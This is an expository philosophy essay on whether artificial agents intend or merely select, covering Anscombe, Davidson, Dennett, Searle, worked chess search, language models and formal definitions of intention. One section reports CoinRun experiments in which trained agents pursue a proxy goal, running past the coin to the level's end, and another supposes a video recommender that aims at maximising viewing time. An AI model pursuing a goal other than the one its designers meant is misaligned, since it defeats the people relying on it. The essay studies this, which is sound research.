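# Selecting and intending: whether artificial agents have intentions

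## What it means to intend, and what a program does when it selects

A person has an intention when they are settled on doing something or bringing something about, or when they act with an aim. Philosophers of action study what intentions are, how they explain behaviour and what sort of being can have them. Whether a computer program can have them is now a practical question, because programs pick options, work towards goals over many steps and produce descriptions of their own behaviour in terms of human motives.

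A route planner is about the simplest case of a program that selects. A driver types in a destination, and the program finds three routes: the motorway in 32 minutes, the old road through town in 41, and the coast road in 58. It displays the motorway, and people naturally say that it is trying to save the driver time. If the driver herself intends to save time, she has made up her mind to hurry, and a few red lights will not change it. She can say what she is doing without checking. She could also look at the sea, decide that arriving early matters less than she thought, and take the coast road. The planner has added up travel times and displayed the route with the smallest total. If a programmer changed one line, it would display the slowest route, and the rest of the program would run exactly as before. Anyone who denies that the planner intends to save time has to say which of the driver's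 features it lacks and why that feature matters.

### Intention and intentionality

In philosophy, "intentionality" has a wider meaning than "intention". Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, follows the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano in defining it as the aboutness of mental states. A belief that it is raining and a dread of rain are both about rain, but neither is an intention. An intention to go home also has intentionality, because it is about going home. A system therefore needs states that are about something in order to intend anything, but having such states does not guarantee that it has intentions.

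Keshet then divides intentionality by its source. Someone who sees a dog in a yard and thinks "there is a dog" has a thought that means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people built the device and interpret it that way; if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. Keshet calls the thought's aboutness intrinsic and the reading's derived. The planner's "32 minutes" looks like the thermometer's reading. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, draws much the same distinction between internal and external intentionality, and adds that only the internal kind gives a system mental states. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires,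 requires only the external kind. Keshet stays neutral on what physically makes aboutness intrinsic, so his distinction is clear for the dog-watcher and the thermometer but harder to apply to anything in between.

Writers on AI sometimes conflate "intention" and "intentionality". Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, use "intentionality" for a profile of behaviour with five dimensions: purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. An evaluator scores each from 0 to 4, and an average of 3.6 or more puts a system in the top band. Their worked example, a hypothetical program that drafts and revises commercial contracts, scores about 3.0. The score measures how far a system behaves like someone who has intentions, not whether it has aboutness in Brentano's sense. Chiappetta and Mahari offer it as a proposal that still needs validation.

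### Three forms of intention

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) calls the founding document of contemporary philosophy of action, begins with the three things that the word "intention" covers. The first is intention for the future, which can exist before a person has done anything about it. On Monday, for example, the driver intends to go to the coast on Saturday. The second is the intention with which a person acts, as when the driver leaves the motorway on Saturday in order to avoid a queue. The third is acting intentionally. The driver turns the wheel intentionally, but she would not be doing so if a wasp stung her and her arm jerked.

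Anscombe proposed that for an action to be intentional, the question "Why?" must apply to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person answers "I did not know I was doing that", but it still applies if she answers "for no particular reason", so idle doodling counts as intentional. Because one action has many descriptions, the agent may know what she is doing under some of them and not under others.

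Anscombe thought it implausible that the word simply has different senses in these uses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) treats explaining what unites them as the main task of the field. Most recent philosophers take intending to be a mental state and use it to explain the other two forms. Some followers of Anscombe deny that it is a state at all. They hold that someone who intends to visit the zoo on Thursday is already on the way to visiting it, however little they have done so far. To find intention in a machine, one would look for an inner state with the right role on the majority view, and for an action in progress, with means that lead to an end, on the other. Anscombe would add that the agent must know this order without having to observe it.

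Some philosophers also think that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. In an example from Anscombe, a man whose job is to pump water into a house keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. He does not want anyone to die. The deaths are a side effect, an outcome that he foresees but does not act in order to produce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he poisons the household intentionally but does not intend to. Anscombe held that the poisoning is not intentional if he can truthfully say, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job". This disagreement suggests that it will be hard to settle whether a program produces its side effects intentionally.

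### Desire, belief and cause

Most later theories start from the account in Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On this account, someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind (Davidson's catch-all for wants, urges, principles and much else) and believes that what she is doing is an action of that kind. He called this pair the primary reason and claimed that it both explains the action and causes it. Anyone who knows the primary reason also knows an intention with which the person acted. If a traveller turns left at a fork because she wants to get to Katmandu, her intention in turning left is to get to Katmandu. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* shows why the account includes the causal claim. Larry goes to Gus the barber, wanting both a haircut and a cream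 soda and believing that he can get either there. Each desire, paired with the matching belief, would make sense of the trip. If Larry in fact went for the haircut, Davidson's explanation is that this desire and belief caused him to go and the other pair did not.

But a desire and a belief can cause a movement without making it intentional. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, points out that Davidson's paper gives only necessary conditions for acting intentionally. Davidson later described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His desire and belief caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he did not let go intentionally. For an action to be intentional, the desire and belief must cause it in the right way, and philosophers still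 argue over what that way is. One popular proposal is that the desire must keep guiding the movement while it happens, which it does not do in the climber's case.

Davidson also came to think that he had started from the wrong form of intention. In 1963 he expected that anyone who understood acting with an intention could easily explain intending to do something later. When he finally worked on it, he found it the hardest of the three forms to explain and came to regard it as basic. A person can want clean teeth and believe that only a trip to the dentist will give her them, yet have no intention of going and stay at home for a year.

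### Selection

Selection, which can be called choice in a thin sense, needs far less than this. It requires several options, information about them, a target set from outside the system (a goal, score or instruction that ranks the options), and a rule that uses the information and the target to pick one. For the route planner, the options are the possible routes, the information is the travel time for each stretch of road, and the target is a low total travel time. The rule is to return the route with the smallest total. If tolls replace travel times, the same rule returns the cheapest route.

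The rule may involve chance. A language model, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a passage, assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The program around it then takes the most probable one or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities. Keshet argues that such a draw is not choosing, because randomness adds variation without making anyone the author of the result. He is right about randomness, since a die is unpredictable but does not choose. But his argument does not address the model's ranking of the options, on which the draw depends, so his case against language models must rest on what he says about meaning and commitment.

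In computing, a program only has to select to count as an agent. The 2020 edition of Russell and Norvig's standard textbook defines artificial intelligence as "the study of agents that receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". Percepts are the data from the agent's sensors. Each agent implements a function f: P* → A, from sequences of percepts to actions, and a rational agent picks the action with the best expected score on some performance measure. Each of these parts matches a part of selection: percepts are the information, actions are the options, the performance measure is the set target and maximising is the rule. Both the route planner and a thermostat are agents in this sense.

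Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, objects that the textbook assumes that such systems act. A sceptic would say that a planner finds roads only in the way that detergent cleans stains. The definition is harmless for engineers, who need a word for a large class of programs, but it does harm when someone assumes that an agent in this sense is also an agent in Davidson's sense, one who acts for reasons.

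Philosophers of AI divide along similar lines. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, adopts Luciano Floridi's contrast between a standard view, on which agency requires mental states that cause intentional action, and a non-standard view, on which agency comes in degrees and starts from mere interaction with an environment. Longin objects that the standard view counts no artificial system as an agent, while the non-standard view counts all of them, along with single biological cells. Neither view distinguishes a robot vacuum cleaner from a program that converses. That is a good reason to divide agency into several criteria, each of which a system might meet or fail separately.

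### Five questions

We can use the following questions to tell whether any system intends or only selects. The route planner is a first example.

1. Does an inner state stand for the outcome and bring about the behaviour? This keeps the skeleton of Davidson's account. Christian List's definition of an intentional agent, as Fourie reports it, requires states that encode how things are, states that encode how the entity would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. List applies it to firms, courts and states. The planner stores a figure of 32 minutes for the motorway, and that figure leads to the display. Whether anything in it encodes how it would like things to be is less clear, since the preference for small totals is only a comparison in the code.

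2. Would the system change course if something else secured the outcome? The idea comes from Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway she would stop watering, so growth is what she intends to cause. More exactly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by one action if a guarantee that another action would cause it too would make that other action just as good for the agent. Guarantee that the coast road also takes 32 minutes, and the planner ranks it level with the motorway, so the planner passes. Suppose the motorway also runs past a stadium. Guaranteeing a stadium on the coast road would change nothing in the ranking, which makes the stadium a side effect. Ward and colleagues claim the test only for the intention with which an agent acts, and set aside intentions for the future and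 intentional action.

3. Does it hold to a plan? *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) repeats a definition of intention by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, "choice with commitment", alongside the planning theory of Michael Bratman, on which an intention screens out options that conflict with it. A driver who has settled on the coast for Saturday turns down a lunch in town. A planner that recomputes everything from scratch every few seconds holds to nothing.

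4. Does it know what it is doing and why, without observing itself? Anscombe called such knowledge practical knowledge. The driver does not work out from the passing scenery that she is heading for the coast. The planner may print "fastest route" beside the motorway, but a programmer wrote those words in advance.

5. Can it judge the end and reject it? Anscombe observed that one can always ask a person who wants something what she wants it for, until she says what is desirable about it. The driver may find her own answer a poor one and drop the aim. That takes judgment, meaning a view on whether the end is worth pursuing, and on many accounts free choice as well, the power to have judged and acted otherwise. In the planner the target ranks the routes, and nothing ranks the target.

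List's definition requires a yes only to the question about inner states. Ward and colleagues require a yes only to the question about changing course, at least for the aim with which a system acts. Keshet comes closest to requiring a yes to all five questions, since his conditions are intrinsic intentionality, commitment, actions that the agent takes as its own, and a free will that consists in acting for reasons. However, these are his conditions for moral responsibility, not for intention alone.

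## A chess program choosing a move

A chess program selects a move much as a route planner selects a route, except that the result also depends on an opponent. Ensmenger (2011) recounts in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that since the mid-1960s computer scientists have compared chess to the fruit fly in genetics, because both are simple and familiar but can teach researchers about more complex systems. Philosophers like the example because programmers know how such a program works, and people who play against it still find it natural to say that it wants to win.

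### A search worked by hand

Suppose the program has only two legal moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The program scores each of the four resulting positions by estimating its own advantage in pawns. The replies to A lead to positions worth 3 and 5, and the replies to B to positions worth 9 and 1. The 9 might stand for winning the opponent's queen, which happens only if the opponent overlooks the threat. So the program compares the lowest score for each move, 3 for A and 1 for B, and plays A because its lowest score is higher. If s(m, r) is the score after move m and reply r, the program plays the m that maximises min_r s(m, r).

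This example has all the parts of selection. The options are A and B, and the information is the position, the rules of chess and the four scores. The set target is a high score, which the programmers chose as a stand-in for checkmate because no program can search most positions to the end of the game. The rule is to choose the option whose lowest score is highest.

People describe this rule by saying that the program assumes the worst reply. If a programmer replaced the minimum with the average, A would be worth 4 and B would be worth 5, so the program would play B. A spectator might say that it had become reckless or that it took its opponent for a beginner, although the only change would be in how it combines two numbers.

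A real program repeats this step many times. It takes the minimum at the opponent's turns and the maximum at its own, and stops when it reaches a set depth or runs out of time. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, two moves by each side give 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences, so programs skip as many as they can. Once the program has valued A at 3 and found a reply to B worth 1, it does not need to score the other reply, because B cannot be worth more than 1. It therefore never calculates the 9 for winning the queen, so a commentator who said that it resisted the temptation to go for the queen would be wrong.

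### Predicting the program's move

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how someone playing against such a program could predict its next move. She could take the physical stance and trace the electricity through the machine. This would work in principle but take far too long. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged computer will do nothing. She could instead take the design stance, assume that the program works as its designers meant it to, and work through its instructions. Anyone can do this for the search above, but Dennett thought that the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

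A player's best hope of predicting the program's move is the intentional stance. She assumes that the program is well designed for chess and works out the most rational move given its goals (checkmate, winning pieces), its constraints (the rules) and its information. If that information includes data showing that she cannot see four moves ahead, she should expect it to set deeper traps. Her predictions will fail wherever the design is worse than she assumes. For example, a program that stops searching just before a recapture will take a pawn that a good player would leave alone.

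In 1971 Dennett claimed only that people can predict what the computer will do by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, not that it really has them. He thought it made no difference to the prediction whether people called them beliefs or "information complexes", and he described the computer's rationality as "pinched and artificial". In *True Believers* (1981), he went further and argued that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense.

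This stronger claim must exclude things that fit the strategy trivially. We can predict that a lectern will stay where it is by saying that it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there. Dennett excludes the lectern because everyone already knew it would not move, so the beliefs and desires add no predictive power. The claim must also hold even if there is a better way to predict the same behaviour. Dennett imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle in a stockbroker's body and so predict the exact finger movements with which he orders 500 shares of General Motors. If they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they have missed a real pattern. People can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

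A chess opponent can do something similar to what the Martians do by installing a second copy of the program, giving it the same position and settings, and in most cases reading off the next move. The intentional stance is then no longer the best way to predict that move. But running the copy does not show what the program has in common with programs that work quite differently, nearly all of which will move a queen that is under attack. Dennett is right that this common pattern exists. However, his further claim that having beliefs and desires consists in fitting such a pattern needs a separate defence, because a critic can accept every prediction and still hold that a belief is an inner state that produces the pattern. Dennett treats the existence of matching inner states as a separate empirical hypothesis. He expected some version of it to prove true of human brains, but did not think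 it had to be.

### A queen that comes out early

Dennett gives the example of a chess program's designer who complained about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually expect to chase that queen around the board. Yet Dennett reported that nothing in the program explicitly represented that thought.

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several programs that would all have prompted the same complaint:

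- One has a general rule to bring out its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances. These usually arise early, when that piece is the queen, so during play the program stores the goal of moving the queen.
- Another considers queen moves only when it finds no acceptable move for a lesser piece. It rates aggressive moves highly, and since few opening moves are aggressive, it reaches the queen too soon.
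- Another uses poor tactics for controlling the centre. Good opponents respond in ways that leave the queen as the only piece that can protect its knights. Getting the queen out is then the opponents' goal.
- Another contains an instruction to move the queen early, which it executes without representing it anywhere that its own reasoning could use.

Cummins argues that executing a rule is different from believing it. A rubber band stretches when someone pulls it, but does not believe that it should. The chess program represents the positions of the pieces, and can use those representations as premises and update them. He thinks these representations are at least candidates for beliefs, but instructions the program merely executes are not.

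Dennett can accept part of this. Against weak opponents who never threaten its knights, the third program will keep its queen at home, so the designer's remark will stop predicting its behaviour and will fail by Dennett's own standard. But the second and fourth programs might play alike in every game, and Dennett would then have to say that they have the same belief. Cummins's account explains more, since a programmer who wanted to remove the habit would have to change the scoring in one program and delete an instruction in the other. His account also matters for intention, because if intending requires an inner state that represents the outcome and causes the behaviour, only the first program could intend to bring its queen out.

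### Thermostats and cheap beliefs

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, argued in his 1979 paper "Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines" that it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. On this view, even a thermostat can have a few beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or too hot.

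One worry about this view is that it attributes beliefs too readily. If even a thermostat has beliefs, saying that a chess program has them is not very informative. Dennett accepts the thermostat as the most minimal case and argues that it differs from a person in degree. A thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. At most it believes that some quantity is too high or too low, and the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it had different attachments. If engineers gave it an eye that could recognise shivering people, some facts about geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel, each addition would reduce the number of other jobs it could do, until in practice only one interpretation of its states fitted. Dennett credits McCarthy with comparing this to codebreaking, where a longer coded message is less likely to have two unrelated readings that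 both make sense.

A chess program does well on one half of this test because it works through a huge number of connected positions, and hardly any reading of them except as chess positions would make sense. It does badly on the other half because its only connection to the world is moves coming in and moves going out. If the pieces stood for regiments and the result decided a real battle, the program would run exactly as before. So there is a fair case that its states are about chess positions, but a much weaker case that it wants to beat the person it is playing.

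*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter requirement, called the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, so "it wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" captures a pattern that physiology misses. A thermostat fails the condition because one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does. The chess program is harder to classify because its sacrifices, retreats and traps look as varied as an animal's ways of finding food, and "it wants to win" unites them. But "it plays the move with the largest minimum score" also unites them, and that description is easy to understand and doesn't mention wants. By this standard, the program may be closer to the thermostat than its play suggests.

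### Searle's objection and Dennett's reply

In 1980 John Searle argued that running a program is never enough to give a machine states that are about anything. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with English instructions for answering strings of Chinese symbols with other strings. People outside read his answers as good Chinese, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program would not understand them either, and that the symbols have meaning only for the people who write and use the program. Likewise, the 3 in the worked search is about a chess position only because people interpret it that way, so its aboutness is, in Keshet's terms, derived.

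In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) explain why many people are persuaded that a computer's intentionality is only derived from that of people. An encyclopedia contains information only because people made it for their own use, and putting it into a computer that answers questions doesn't change that. A chess computer seems more independent, since it has the goal of defeating its opponent, but that goal is also artificial and derived. They add that this reasoning is not really an argument.

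Dennett's reply starts from a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine goes into a physical state, Q. Some worthless metal discs also put it into Q, and its owners count those cases as mistakes. Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama, where for some years the quarter-balboa was so similar to the quarter that vending machines could not tell them apart. Both coins put the machine into Q, but if the local drinks company chose it to detect quarter-balboas, accepting an American quarter is now the mistake. Although nothing inside the machine has changed, the meaning of Q has, because it depends on what the machine is there to do.

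Searle could agree with all of this, because the machine is an artefact. Dennett claims, more controversially, that the same holds for people. He argues that natural selection designed human beings as "survival machines" for their genes, a phrase he takes from the biologist Richard Dawkins, and that human thoughts get their aboutness from what selection designed them to do. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalled his surprise that philosophers dismissed this as too radical when the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

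But one can accept the biology and still reject the comparison. The engineer who built the coin detector had thoughts about quarters, and on Searle's view the machine gets its meaning from them. Natural selection has no thoughts that could supply meaning in this way; traits spread because creatures that have them leave more offspring. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* examines whether Dennett's reply is biologically plausible. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) finds four claims in Dennett's discussion: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only the derived kind, that the two kinds do not differ, and that the original kind does not exist. The paper concludes that he establishes none of them for thoughts. The claims are also hard to combine, because saying that humans have only derived intentionality means little if it does not differ from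 the original kind.

Dennett's example of a shopping list has a similar difficulty. He says that if a shopper memorises her list instead of writing it down, whatever stores the items in her brain has the same status as the ink. But ink guides the shopping only because she reads it, and nobody inside her head reads the memory. Dennett himself wrote in 1971 that a theory which posits inner messages assumes an intelligent reader, and must replace that reader with a mechanism. The memory seems to get its meaning from directly guiding what she does. This counts against the comparison with ink, but it does not help Searle much, because the chess program's record of the board also guides its moves without anyone reading it.

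Dennett's reply therefore works against one form of the objection. If coming from a design process made a system's aboutness second-hand, human aboutness, which evolution produced, would be second-hand too. Searle needs more than the fact that programmers built the machine, but he can still appeal to how people use it. A father who wants to lose to his small daughter can change the rule so that the program plays the move with the smallest minimum instead of the largest. In the worked search it would then play B, which used to rank worst. Whether such moves count as blunders depends on what the father wants. A human player who blunders while trying to win has made a mistake by her own standard, whatever anyone else wanted from the game. Dennett's argument from evolution does not show that the program has such a standard.

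### From wanting to intending

Even if Dennett is right about belief and desire, and the program believes its knight is in danger and wants to win, it may still not intend anything. Dennett's 1971 definition includes intentions among the states people ascribe to such systems, but the method in *True Believers* never uses intention. The interpreter works out what the system ought to believe and want, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

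This may be enough for the intention with which an agent acts. Suppose that move A wins a rook, and that the program would have been just as ready to play another move that was sure to win the rook. This is roughly the test that Ward and colleagues propose. An interpreter then has about as much reason to say that the program played A in order to win the rook as to say that it wants to win the game.

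Intention for the future is harder to ascribe. It requires more than a desire and a matching belief, as in Davidson's example of the trip to the dentist. The chess program starts a new search after each reply from the opponent. Many programs examine the best line from the last search first, because this lets them skip more of the alternatives, but they give that line no extra points for having been the plan. If another move now scores a tenth of a pawn more, the program plays that instead. A human player who has decided to attack the king will often pass up small gains to keep the attack going, and an opponent who notices this can predict her moves better. So by Dennett's standard, there is reason to ascribe an intention for the future to the human player, but very little reason to ascribe one to the program.

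In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*, Dennett warns against exaggerating such differences. He compares the world champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997. He argues that nobody, least of all Kasparov, knows how Kasparov's brain finds good moves, so there is no evidence yet that his means are so unlike the computer's. This is a good point about how the two find their moves, but Anscombe's practical knowledge is knowledge of what one is doing. Kasparov may have no idea how a sacrifice occurred to him, yet he knows without watching his hand that he is giving up a bishop to expose the king.

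O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, asks what else an intentional agent might need, and compares a cat with a child. The cat is stalking a pigeon when it notices a dog, feels fear and retreats. The child is reaching for an apple when her friend protests. The child thinks it would be wrong to take the apple because it belongs to her friend, and decides to leave it. O'Brien supposes that the cat, unlike the child, does not recognise that it has more than one option and does not treat anything as a reason. The chess program, unlike this cat, lists its options and compares them, but like the cat it has no view about whether it ought to be doing what it does. O'Brien is inclined to allow a general category of intentional agents that includes the cat, so the lack of such a view would not by itself exclude the program.

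She also doubts whether a computer with states like beliefs and desires would control its own behaviour. She imagines one that suppresses a desire its designer gave it 80% of the time and acts on it the other 20%. The designer no longer settles what the computer does, but the computer may still be only a place where causes operate, not the source of its actions. Philosophers in Davidson's tradition reply that an agent controls an action when its own mental states cause and guide the action in the right way. On their view, the question is whether the program's states are rich enough to count as an agent's mental states.

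### Interpreting language models

Similar arguments now support claims about language models. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin with the view that a model is like a photocopier or a printing press, which passes on information without creating new content. They defend this view against the objection that models write new sentences, since even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from text that people wrote. But they see a problem when a model introduces a new name for a new thing, because no person has used the name in that way. Interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if ascribing them explains its behaviour well, can solve this simply by saying that the model intended the name to refer to that thing.

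In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation, including theories based on the information an internal state carries, what causes it, and what it is for. If they are right, models could meet Cummins's demand for states that actually represent something. That would support ascribing beliefs to models, but whether they have desires and intentions would still depend on what they are disposed to do.

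Language models are harder to interpret than chess programs because their goals are less clear. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, points out that people converse for reasons. They ask a question, for example, because they want to know something and believe that the hearer may know it. To ascribe a reason to a model, an interpreter has to decide what it wants. In chess the goal is clear before the game begins, but a language model might want to inform the user, to please the user or to produce a likely continuation of the text. If someone asks for the capital of France, a model with any of these desires would answer "Paris". The desires would lead to different answers only when the true answer is unwelcome or unusual, so a long record of ordinary conversations may be little evidence of which desire, if any, the model has.

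Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's outputs could have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, and that it cannot plausibly have them. An interpretationist will deny the second premise and say that a model has these intentions if ascribing them explains its behaviour well enough. The dispute would not arise in this form in chess, because a knight attacks the same squares whatever the player who moved it intended.

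## A game agent trained to collect a coin

The target of a chess program is easy to find, because its programmers wrote down how to score a position. Many other programs contain no such scoring rule, because engineers produce them by reinforcement learning. The program acts in some environment and receives a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts it so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The program is usually a neural network that begins with roughly random moves and may play well after millions of them. Its policy is the rule it ends up with for choosing an action in each situation. The reward is the set target, but it is used only during training. The finished network turns the picture on the screen into a move, and it would make the same moves if someone removed the reward from the game. Nobody has written down what such a network aims at, if it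 aims at anything, so researchers have to work it out from what it does.

### Running past the coin

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced the video game CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test how well agents handle levels they weren't trained on. A character starts at the far left, and a coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between. The level ends when the character reaches the coin, dies by hitting an obstacle, or has played for 1,000 time steps. The coin is the only source of reward.

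In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in new surroundings but behaves as if it were pursuing something other than what earned the reward. If the character had died or got stuck, that would have been a failure of ability instead.

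An agent can collect many coins without having learned to seek them. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the researchers moved it. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a character crossing a level will often run into the coin on the way. The researchers thought the 3.63-point difference could plausibly come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

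During training, "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour whichever rule is easier to learn, for instance because it depends on simpler features of the picture or gives more frequent feedback. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about leaving descendants.

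Every training level put the coin at the end, so the agent never had to choose between the two. It did not weigh the goal it had been given against another and reject it, as a driver might who decides that the sea matters more than arriving early. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

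### The end, the wall or the right

The first agent may have been aiming for the end of the level, for the tall wall that used to be next to the coin, or simply moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. An agent aiming for the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

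Their training method combines an actor, which picks the moves, with a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and so guides the actor's training. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run with the passable wall, the estimate was highest when the character was just to the left of the wall, but the actor kept running.

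This bears on whether the agent acts for a reason in Davidson's sense, which requires that a want and a matching belief cause the action. The critic's estimate is the closest thing the system has to a want, because it ranks situations as better or worse. But the trained actor chooses its moves without using the critic, and its behaviour at the wall does not fit the critic's ranking. The actor also has no separate step for predicting where a move will lead, such as a chess program's search. An internal representation of a destination may still guide its moves, but a behavioural experiment cannot show this directly.

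### A definition of the intended outcome

Ward and colleagues try to say exactly what it would take for such an agent to have been aiming for the coin. They start from the test already tried on the route planner, whether guaranteeing the outcome under another action would make that action just as good, and express it as an inequality:

E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU_{Y_π|W}]

- π is the policy that the agent follows, and π̂ is another policy that it could have followed instead. The alternatives come from a reference set, which whoever applies the definition has to choose.
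- U is utility, a number for how good the result is for the agent, and Σ adds up its different sources.
- E is the expected value, the average over everything that might happen, weighted by how likely the agent believes it to be.
- Y is the set of outcomes under examination, and W is the set of circumstances in which the guarantee holds. The subscript Y_π|W means that in those circumstances the outcomes in Y turn out as they would have under π, although the agent is following π̂.

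The left-hand side is the value of what the agent did, and the right-hand side is the value of the alternative with the outcomes in Y guaranteed. If the alternative is then at least as good as π, those outcomes were enough to explain why the agent preferred π.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays 100 and the fire costs Bob 10. Burning the garage is then worth 90 to him, and not burning it is worth 0. If Bob were certain to get the money even without a fire, not burning would be worth 100, which is more than 90, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be wrecked even without a fire, not burning would still be worth 0, which is less than 90, so the wreck was a side effect, even though Bob knew it would happen.

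The definition also requires Y to be minimal, which means that no smaller set of outcomes taken from Y would satisfy the inequality. Without this requirement, the definition would imply that Bob intended the wreck. If both the money and the wreck are guaranteed, not burning is worth 100, so the pair satisfies the inequality. But the money alone also satisfies it, so the pair is not minimal and the wreck does not count as intended.

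The definition uses sets because people often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax. She receives the charity's newsletter as a side effect. Suppose that each of the three benefits is worth 6 to her, the newsletter is worth nothing and the donation costs 10. Donating is then worth 18 − 10 = 8. If she were sure of one benefit without donating, keeping her money would be worth only 6 and she would still donate, but if she were sure of any two, it would be worth 12 and she would keep it. She intends all three benefits because each belongs to such a minimal pair, but she doesn't intend the newsletter, which belongs to none.

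### What the definition repairs

The approach builds on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which first defines intending to affect something, using much the same comparison. This definition alone doesn't identify which result the agent wanted. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends to bring about a particular result only if that result is the best of those the agent thinks its action might have.

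Ward and colleagues object that the best possible result may be one the agent cannot control. They imagine a program that recommends videos to maximise viewing time. It scores 1 when a user watches a video and 2 when a user happens to fall asleep with the app running. The program cannot make anyone fall asleep, but 2 is the best possible score. By the earlier definition, the program therefore intends the long viewing time that comes from sleeping users rather than the ordinary viewing for which it picked the videos.

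The set of circumstances W solves this problem. If a user will fall asleep whatever the program recommends, guaranteeing the viewing time changes nothing, so a minimal W leaves that case out. If a user is awake and would turn off a dull video, guaranteeing that she watches makes the dull video as good as the addictive one. The program therefore intends viewing only where its choice makes a difference. More generally, Ward and colleagues prove that under their definition an agent can intentionally cause only what its decision actually causes in its own model of the world.

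Other difficulties carry over from the earlier definition, including the choice of alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist who can pay for 5 schools and 4 clinics, or for 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme has an overhead of 1. He picks the first programme, which is worth 8. If the 5 schools are guaranteed, the second programme is worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so the schools alone satisfy the inequality and he seems not to have intended the clinics. If the only alternative is to do nothing, neither the schools (5) nor the clinics (4) reach 8 alone, but together they are worth 9, so he intended both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the second answer, as most people would, but they reach it by choosing the reference set that gives it.

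The result also depends on how finely the modeler divides the outcomes. In one version of the trolley problem, a man pulls a lever that sends a runaway trolley into one person, whose body stops it before it reaches five others. If the hit and the death are separate events in the model, the man intends the hit but not the death, because the hit alone stops the trolley. If they are a single event, he intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a single event when he cannot imagine hitting the person without killing them.

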